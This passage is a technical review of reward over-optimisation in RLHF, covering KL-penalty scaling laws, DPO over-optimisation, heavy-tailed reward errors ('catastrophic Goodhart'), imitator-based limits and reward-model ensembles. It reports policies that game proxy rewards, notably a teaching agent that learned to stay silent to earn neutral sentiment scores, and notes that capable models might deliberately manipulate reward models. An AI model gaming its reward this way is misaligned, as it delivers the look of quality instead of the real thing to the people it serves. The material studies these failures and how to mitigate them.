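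With a better proxy, the model can move further before true quality peaks. In the reinforcement-learning fits, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as they grew. The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest change in β moves it a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400. For the same reason, a small error in β makes the predicted peak unreliable.

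More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, while four passes over the same data did no better than one. α and β did not change with the amount of data in any simple way, so the study gave no formula for how far a policy can move with a given dataset.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same for both policies. The researchers had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy faster, though they compared only two sizes.

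Retraining the proxy on fresh labels during the run should help as well. If a policy covers distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and both constants stay the same, adding up the stages gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus adds βd log k to the gold reward. This calculation assumes that distances add up across stages. It must fail for large k, because it implies that the gold reward can grow without limit. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

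All these results measure disagreement between two reward models. The experiment can't detect a bias that the gold model shares with the proxy, or a difference between the gold model and what people want. The laws may also underestimate over-optimisation by more capable models, which could manipulate a reward model deliberately. The researchers did not think their own models could do this.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

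Gao and colleagues repeated a PPO run with several KL penalty coefficients. The penalised policies stopped moving away from the reference model sooner, so their gold reward also levelled off sooner. But when the researchers plotted gold reward against KL divergence, all the runs lay on the same curve. A policy 20 nats from the reference model had about the same gold reward whether or not it was trained with a penalty, so adding a penalty affected gold reward much like stopping the run early.

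The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. The theory predicts this, since no policy at the same KL divergence from the pretrained model or less has a higher proxy reward than the target distribution. Without the penalty, some of the divergence comes from changes that earn no reward, and the penalty discourages these. Gold reward did not measurably increase, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider in the penalised runs.

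This is the strongest evidence that the penalty adds little to a simple limit on distance, but it comes from one setup, in which the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs without the penalty were also restrained, because PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which slows the drift from the starting point. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

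By contrast, Lambert states that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though it may require more training steps. The two claims may each hold in different settings, but Gao and colleagues' measurements don't support Lambert's.

Two policies with equal gold reward can still differ. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the safety of models that predict text, points out that if a policy trained with the KL penalty earns more proxy reward than an unpenalised one at the same KL distance from the pretrained model, the two must be different policies. They may therefore behave differently on new prompts, and an average score on familiar prompts would not reveal this.

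Other methods can change the relationship between KL divergence and true reward. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, training for more steps between resets of the reference model gave more true reward at the same KL divergence, though it took more computation. The method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restricts the policy to the kinds of responses on which the reward model was trained. It avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences than those at which the ordinary penalty failed. The paper attributes this to a difference between the responses near the reference model and those the reward model can score reliably. A KL limit tight enough to exclude every response with an unreliable score also excludes many with reliable scores.

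*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recommends correcting the reward rather than tightening the KL limit, because a tighter limit only shrinks the region in which the policy maximises the same faulty reward.

### DPO over-optimises too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss stops rewarding a larger gap once the preferred response is ahead by a fixed margin. They tried seven KL coefficients for each method, and GPT-4 judged the results against the human-written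 summaries.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. Over-optimisation was worst in small models. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences at the same settings and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than the other two methods, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation.

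Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the policy's implicit reward predicted preferences was clearly related to the win rate. Developers therefore have to judge samples from several checkpoints to find the best one. The win rate still fell after a correction for DPO's tendency to write longer and longer responses, so the policies were exploiting more than length.

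Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and that is the shape of the best-of-n law. The data therefore show a peak but are not enough to choose between these two formulas.

### A ceiling on the true reward

The fitted laws describe particular experiments. One can also prove a limit on how much true reward any policy can gain within a KL budget K, using the fact that no policy scores above β log Z on the KL-regularised objective. (From here on, β is the KL coefficient again.) Rearranged, this says that

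average reward of π ≤ βK + β log Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. The inequality holds for every positive β and for any reward r, including a true reward that nobody can observe. Suppose the true rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then log Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²), and subtracting μ from both sides gives

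gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

Since this is true for every β, we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, β = σ/√(2K). Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A policy can thus gain at most 2 standard deviations of true reward with 2 nats of KL divergence, 4 with 8 nats and 6 with 18 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a √KL bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) includes a similar limit for best-of-n.

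*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the bound with an exact result for the reward that the policy optimises. Moving from the reference model to the target distribution raises this reward by

β × (KL(π*, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π*))

In the example with answers A, B and C at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.68 and 0.47 nats. Their sum, 1.15, equals the rise in expected reward from 0.40 to 1.55. When rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the target distribution reaches the ceiling. According to the paper, real rewards are usually not normal.

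A policy can approach the ceiling on true reward only if its proxy reward is accurate enough to identify the best responses. How accurate the proxy is depends on how many comparisons it was trained on.

### How much data a KL budget needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the number of comparisons, M, to the calculation. They assume a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses M pairs to compare, and neither this choice nor the reference model depends on the rewards.

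M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average reward of μ, and no gain. Even a policy with an unlimited KL budget can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which follows from a minimisation like the one above. Both limits apply at once:

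gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

If p is 1% and M is 300,000, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, so the comparisons can support a gain of at most 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the logarithm to 11.0 and the maximum gain to 4.7σ.

Aouad and colleagues show that a simple procedure comes close to this ceiling. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and ranks them by comparing every pair, which takes no more than M comparisons. For each prompt, the policy draws up to eᴷ of the ranked responses that are possible answers and returns the highest-ranked one. When K and the amount of data are large, its gain is close to σ√(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The same law holds for noisy human choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, though it may take more data to appear.

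As a practical rule, K should grow like log(pM), so each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats. A smaller K leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger K relies on the proxy to distinguish responses it has learned nothing about.

The rule describes how the KL budget grows, but it can't be used to calculate the budget for a real dataset because nobody knows p. The theoretical model also predicts that the true reward will level off rather than fall. In the proof, the proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, so maximising it can't reduce the expected true reward. Neural reward models make systematic errors that this ideal proxy does not, and the rule doesn't give the budget at which those errors begin to do harm.

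### Testing the law for data

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family as the gold model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 chatbot prompts and compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to select one of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n.

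They then fitted this peak reward with a constant plus a multiple of a function of M, trying several functions. The table shows the share of the variation (R²) that each one explains for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels.

| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √(log M). Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √(log M) is nearly linear in log M. For the smallest proxy, the two logarithmic fits were statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels log M fitted very slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) had a small but significant advantage.

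The law also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the target distribution, which they approximated by weighting the 8,192 responses by exp(r/β). With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fits were less close but still good (R² of about 0.95 to 0.96).

These fits test the height of the peak but not the number of nats at which it occurs, so the rule for choosing K is still supported mainly by theory. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed. For the four prompts the researchers examined, low scores formed a longer tail than high ones. The law seems to hold despite this, but a long tail of high scores would test it more severely.

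A larger limitation is that Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. They only selected or reweighted responses that the reference model had already written. PPO can train a policy to produce text that would not appear in 8,192 samples from the reference model, and a proxy reward is most likely to be badly wrong on such text. The study also used no human preferences.

### Nats from different methods are not comparable

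A KL limit that suits best-of-n can be far too small for PPO. Best-of-n increases KL only by choosing responses with a higher reward. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-512 gains about 3.0 standard deviations of proxy reward for 5.2 nats, close to the maximum of 3.2 for that KL. PPO changes the network's weights, which also alters many things that have no effect on the reward. A change of format alone, such as always answering directly, can add several nats even if the answers are no better.

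Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with log n. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but reached a higher peak gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human judges, who rated summaries from PPO and best-of-n about equally at the same average proxy reward, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model.

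A small KL divergence can also hide an important change, because it is an average over prompts. A policy that moves 7 nats on one prompt in a thousand and stays the same on the rest has an average divergence of 0.007 nats.

KL divergence is still useful for comparing runs of the same method on the same task, where Gao and colleagues found consistent peaks in true quality. According to Lambert, researchers also watch it during training because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. But the 8 nats reached by best-of-8,192 sampling can't serve as a limit for PPO, because Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisation models, trained with PPO, had KL divergences of 14 to 18 nats.

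## When the penalty does not protect against a wrong reward

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among outputs that the reward model can score accurately. To see when this fails, write the proxy reward of a response as V + X, where V is its true reward and X is the reward model's error. The target distribution is then proportional to

π_ref × exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

The same β divides the true quality V and the error X, so a stronger penalty weakens the influence of both. How much true quality remains depends on how the errors are distributed over the reference model's outputs.

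### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty protects against a wrong reward depends on the largest errors in the reward. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. The normal distribution has a light tail, while financial returns and power laws such as t⁻² have heavy ones.

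Suppose the true reward V and the error X both have light tails and are independent of each other on the reference model's outputs. The factor exp(X/β) then has no effect on the distribution of V, so the target has the same average true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. If V has no upper limit, this average grows without limit as β falls to zero. The error only increases the KL divergence needed for a given gain. If V and X are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the target at β = 0.5 gains 2 standard deviations of true reward at a KL divergence of 4 nats, compared with 2 nats if there were no error.

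If X has a heavy tail, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite for every β, so the target distribution doesn't exist. Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is t⁻². Responses that score above a million then have probability 10⁻¹². Consider a policy that produces them with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model. Its average reward is higher by at least about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and its KL divergence is

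0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.021 − 0.001 = 0.02 nats

With normally distributed rewards, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the mean reward by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Here, raising the share of responses that score above a billion to one in a million also adds at least 1,000 to the mean, with a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. The mean proxy reward can therefore grow without bound under any nonzero limit on the KL divergence, however small.

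The policy has gained almost nothing of value, because 999 of every 1,000 responses come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward has a light tail, the most it can increase shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. They call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in true reward "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

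The results for heavy tails do not require V and X to be independent, but the reassuring result for light tails does. A weaker condition, that the error averages zero at every level of true quality, is not enough. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. However high one sets the bar for the proxy score, the average true reward of the responses that pass it approaches 1 and not infinity. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favours the top of the middle range.)

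These theorems prove that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. PPO learns only from responses it samples, and a response with probability 10⁻¹² is unlikely to appear in a run that samples a few million. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They are more worried about runs that cap the KL divergence or steer it to a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the divergence can't grow, the policy can still raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere to offset the added divergence.

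### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling alone. The Pythia model's scores on the random strings and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were both roughly normal. Starling's scores on the random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier, which left the result ambiguous.

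Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method developed for attacking chatbots. The best string they found scored about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, but its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. This is the opposite of the catastrophic case, in which a policy can get extreme rewards with little KL divergence.

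The evidence suggests that these two models are not prone to catastrophic Goodhart, though a stronger search might find worse strings. It also covers only the models' scores, not their errors, which nobody can observe. A light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely, but error and quality could still be dependent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. If so, the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF so far.

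Developers can often rule out the catastrophic case by putting an upper limit on the reward, but this can introduce another error. For example, an agent that trades shares and receives a clipped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

The penalty can also fail because of the reference model. A pretrained model imitates the people who wrote its training data, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a policy can stay close to this imitator without staying close to the people. Suppose people never take some action, the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, and the policy copies the imitator exactly. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite. Pretraining does not prevent this, because it minimises KL(people,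 imitator), which rises only slightly when the imitator gives a small probability to things that people never do.

Their main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and favours those with short programs. It has four steps:

1. In a situation unlike any in its data, the imitator can't rule out many actions that the demonstrators would never take, so it gives them some probability.
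2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and amplify them.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward can have short descriptions, such as "search for the actions that score highest".
4. The imitator is especially reluctant to rule out behaviour with a short description.

The proof takes any hypothesis that fits the data and adds a clause to start maximising reward once event E happens. If E has never happened, the new hypothesis fits the data just as well. If the clause takes 30 bits of program, the new hypothesis has at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. The imitator therefore assigns the switch to reward maximisation a probability of around one in a billion, and making the switch adds about 30 × log 2 = 21 nats to a policy's KL divergence from the imitator. This amount does not depend on how long the policy then continues to maximise reward or how appalled the demonstrators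 would be.

More data helps very little, because it rules out only clauses whose triggering event has already occurred, and new events that are simple to describe keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

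### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the agent's reference model. The reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1 by a classifier. They could not find a KL coefficient that worked. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They therefore built a policy network that cannot exceed a set KL budget, and gave it 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens.

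With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to reply with nothing, which counts as neutral and gives a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which continued silence was likely even under Mixtral itself. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

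A KL budget of 10 nats can make a habit of behaviour that the pretrained model shows in only one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations repeatedly ignore remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" even that often. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the pretrained model of it, but they didn't measure how often such conversations occur in the training data. The experiment also doesn't test step 3, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

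In practice, KL divergence is better measured per episode than per token. In a longer conversation with the same total budget, the agent limited to 20 nats was silent in a larger share of its turns, even though its divergence per token was lower.

### An imitator that asks for help

They propose replacing the reference model with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives the actions "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.4, it asks a person what to do.

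If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. Requests for help also become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

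Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this approach where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might not include the hypothesis that matters. A policy kept this close to human behaviour would also lack some of the abilities of a more capable system.

### How much a safe objective must contain

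In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to maximise. Their agent knows its environment and receives a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The first is the value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of human preferences, as when a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. The second is the value of skilfully maximising a reward unrelated to human preferences, which could rearrange the world in arbitrary ways and which they expect to be far worse.

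Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits that the proxy must carry about the true reward to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ KL(threshold, baseline) / attainability

The KL divergence here is between two yes-or-no distributions whose probabilities of "yes" are these values. The baseline is slightly above the value of maximising an unrelated reward. Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome it aims for, averaged over possible environments and taken for the easiest outcome. It matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and has to specify enough good ones to cover the alternatives.

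For a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of one in a million and an attainability of one in a billion, the minimum is about 9 billion bits. A human comparison supplies at most one bit, so it would take about 9 billion comparisons to reach the minimum from comparisons alone. But reward models also start from language models that have learned much about human preferences from text, so labelers would not have to supply all the information. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers, as illustrations rather than measurements. Describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

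The theorem's strongest assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reward gives no information about the others. An extended version lets groups of similar outcomes share a reward but still assumes that the groups are independent. This excludes most of the patterns that make preferences learnable, such as people's dislike of being deceived in almost any setting.

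The same paper also proves a positive result for constrained agents, called Goldilocks' Law. It replaces full maximisation with the KL-regularised objective, using the best uninformed policies as the reference. If those policies are not all equally good in practice, then however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some penalty strength give a better true outcome than the uninformed policies do. The theorem supports the intuition that a crude objective can be useful when optimised lightly but disastrous when optimised heavily, though it doesn't identify the right strength for a given proxy or show that the gain is large.

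### Penalising where the policy ends up

Other researchers keep a penalty but change what it measures. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ on the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Elsewhere the two can differ arbitrarily. With both gains measured in standard deviations, they prove that

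true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the measure behind χPO. At ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 with a χ² of 6.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63. If χ² rises to 16, the guarantee disappears.

The policy in the power-law example has a χ² of about a million and a KL divergence of 0.02. The theorem requires rewards with finite variance, which that example lacks.

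Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the choices made in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy reward penalised the cost of insulin, a policy could stay close to the reference policy's choices by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

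The table shows the true reward in five environments, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
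| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse in every environment, but in two of them it produced no real improvement over the reference policy. For the chatbot, a whole response counts as one action, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same, and only the choice of divergence differs. The gain from using χ² instead of KL was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Occupancy should matter more for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

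In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that these results used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength, which is impossible in practice. They also found that the trained policies still reached situations the reference policy never visits, where the guarantee does not hold. The method estimates occupancy with a network that learns to tell the two policies apart, and this network was trained too little.

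Their alternative considers every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and maximises the true reward in the worst case. In the example with ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 6.25, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.63 to 0.70. In experiments it gave better worst-case results than the earlier method and stayed competitive on true reward. The developer still has to guess the correlation.

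### Several reward models

One can also try to improve the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and compares three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. If three models score a response at 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, the average is 3.4, so one faulty model can still steer the policy towards that response. The lowest score, 2.0, is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response.

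Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members make. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and that they worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even with separate pretraining runs, the policy exploited errors that all the members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the members' average reward, including any bias they share. For example, if every labeler prefers copied summaries, every reward model trained on their choices will give copied summaries higher scores.

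### Planning for errors in the reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a single reward model but assumes its scores for a prompt may be wrong by up to δ in total. The standard robust approach picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward. The paper instead minimises worst-case regret. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy one could have chosen knowing the true rewards.

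Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 3, and δ is 3. The policy with the best worst-case reward gives B and C probability 0.5 each, even though C scores much higher. The policy with the least worst-case regret gives C 0.83 and B 0.17. In training, minimizing regret adds a bonus to the reward of responses that score well but that the policy rarely produces. KL divergence sets δ instead of acting as a penalty, so the method allows for larger errors in the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model.

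The experiments trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without a KL penalty and used a separate reward model as the judge. The table gives the highest true reward each method reached during training.

| Method | Peak true reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Least worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble, penalised for disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
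| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 33 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

Both ensembles peaked lower than GRPO and PPO, which had no protection beyond clipping. This conflicts with the more favourable results from 2023, but peaks only show how well each method does if its run is stopped at the ideal moment, and ensembles may help more when it isn't. Liu and colleagues also found that an ensemble gave only a limited improvement in their chatbot environment. The evidence for regret comes from one small policy and a judge that is itself a reward model, so regret's lead over GRPO may not carry over to human preferences.

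### Limiting damage without repairing the reward

The regret paper also contains an inequality that expresses what a KL limit can guarantee. For any λ > 0,

average |X| under π ≤ (KL(π, π_ref) + log(average of exp(λ|X|) under π_ref)) / λ

If the errors on the reference model's outputs are normal with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best λ limits the policy's average error to about 2.3 at a KL divergence of 2 nats and 4.2 at 8 nats. If the errors have a heavy tail, the logarithm is infinite and the inequality gives no limit. A KL limit restricts how far training can amplify the errors, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate on the reference model's outputs.

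This supports the view that KL control limits the damage from a wrong reward without repairing the reward. But the penalty can in effect correct some scores, because the reference model carries its own information about what good text looks like. When the reward model overrates gibberish, the penalty offsets the high score because gibberish has a low probability under the reference model. It can't do this for errors that are plausible under the reference model, such as a copied summary or a silent teacher.

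In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, the penalty prevented a collapse when a language model judged the answers. But replacing the judge with an exact check raised accuracy much further, even without a penalty.

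## Why outputs become less varied despite the penalty

The target distribution gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers although others are as good. Yet models fine-tuned with the penalty do give the same answers repeatedly, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula for the target distribution. The two papers disagree about how small an answer's probability can be before the answer counts as lost.

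### The ratio between two answers

Dividing the target probability of answer a by that of answer b cancels the partition function. In logarithms,

log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

Suppose answers a and b have equal rewards and the reference model makes a nine times as likely as b. Because the rewards are equal, the target distribution keeps this 9:1 ratio for every β.

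Suppose the reference model makes answers a and b equally likely, but a has a reward 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1, the reward gap divided by β is 5, so the odds in favor of a are e⁵, or about 148:1. Answer b still has a positive probability, but there is about an even chance that 100 samples will not include it. With a reward gap of only 0.1 and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the odds are e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ to 1, so b will practically never appear.

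If the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, the reward term favours that answer while the KL penalty favours the more common one. The two effects cancel when β, the weight on the penalty, equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log-probability under the reference model. With 9:1 odds and a reward gap of 0.5, this happens at β = 0.5 / log 9 ≈ 0.23. The trained policy mostly gives the more common answer when β is well above this value and the rarer one when β is well below it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this rule in a small simulation. It predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With many good answers, usually no single β balances them all.

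### Collapse without a failure of training

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings define a target distribution in which one answer has most of the probability. This happens when β is small and rewards differ, or when good answers have equal rewards but the reference model gives one of them a much higher probability. In either case, even perfect optimisation would produce a repetitive model.

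Many researchers instead attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. When the policy can't match the target distribution, minimising KL(π, target) tends to concentrate the policy on one of the target's peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this applies to very restricted distributions, such as a single bell curve, and not to a model flexible enough to match every peak.

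Changing the penalty to KL(π_ref, π) changes the target distribution but doesn't necessarily make it varied. If two outputs have equal rewards and the reference model favors one by 9:1, the target keeps those odds. If the outputs instead have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.5, the odds at β = 0.1 fall from 148:1 under KL(π, π_ref) to about 10:1 under the new penalty. At β = 0.001, the new penalty still gives odds of about 1,000:1.

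The argument is strongest for learned rewards, which almost never give two outputs exactly the same score. It explains less when a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1. The target distribution then keeps the correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model, which explains why a rare correct answer stays rare but not why it becomes rarer.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment suggests that there is also another cause. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With an ordinary penalty and β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. But the target contains both numbers in their original proportions, so the outputs of these runs were less varied than the target.

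### Paying extra for rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target itself is varied. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that pass, the program takes the one most likely under the reference model as the anchor z. Each good response y then receives

new reward = r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

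In the 9:1 example at β = 0.1, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 9 ≈ 0.22. This exactly offsets its lower probability under the reference model, so the target gives all good responses the same probability.

In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often. The gains on open-ended chat were smaller. Training Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward gave an average of 3.88 distinct kinds of answer without MARA and 4.14 with it, a difference within the margin of error. Combining MARA with the KL(π_ref, π) penalty raised the average to 4.62. Both MARA versions also scored higher on a second reward model not used in training. But their answers were still more similar in meaning than the model's answers before this training.

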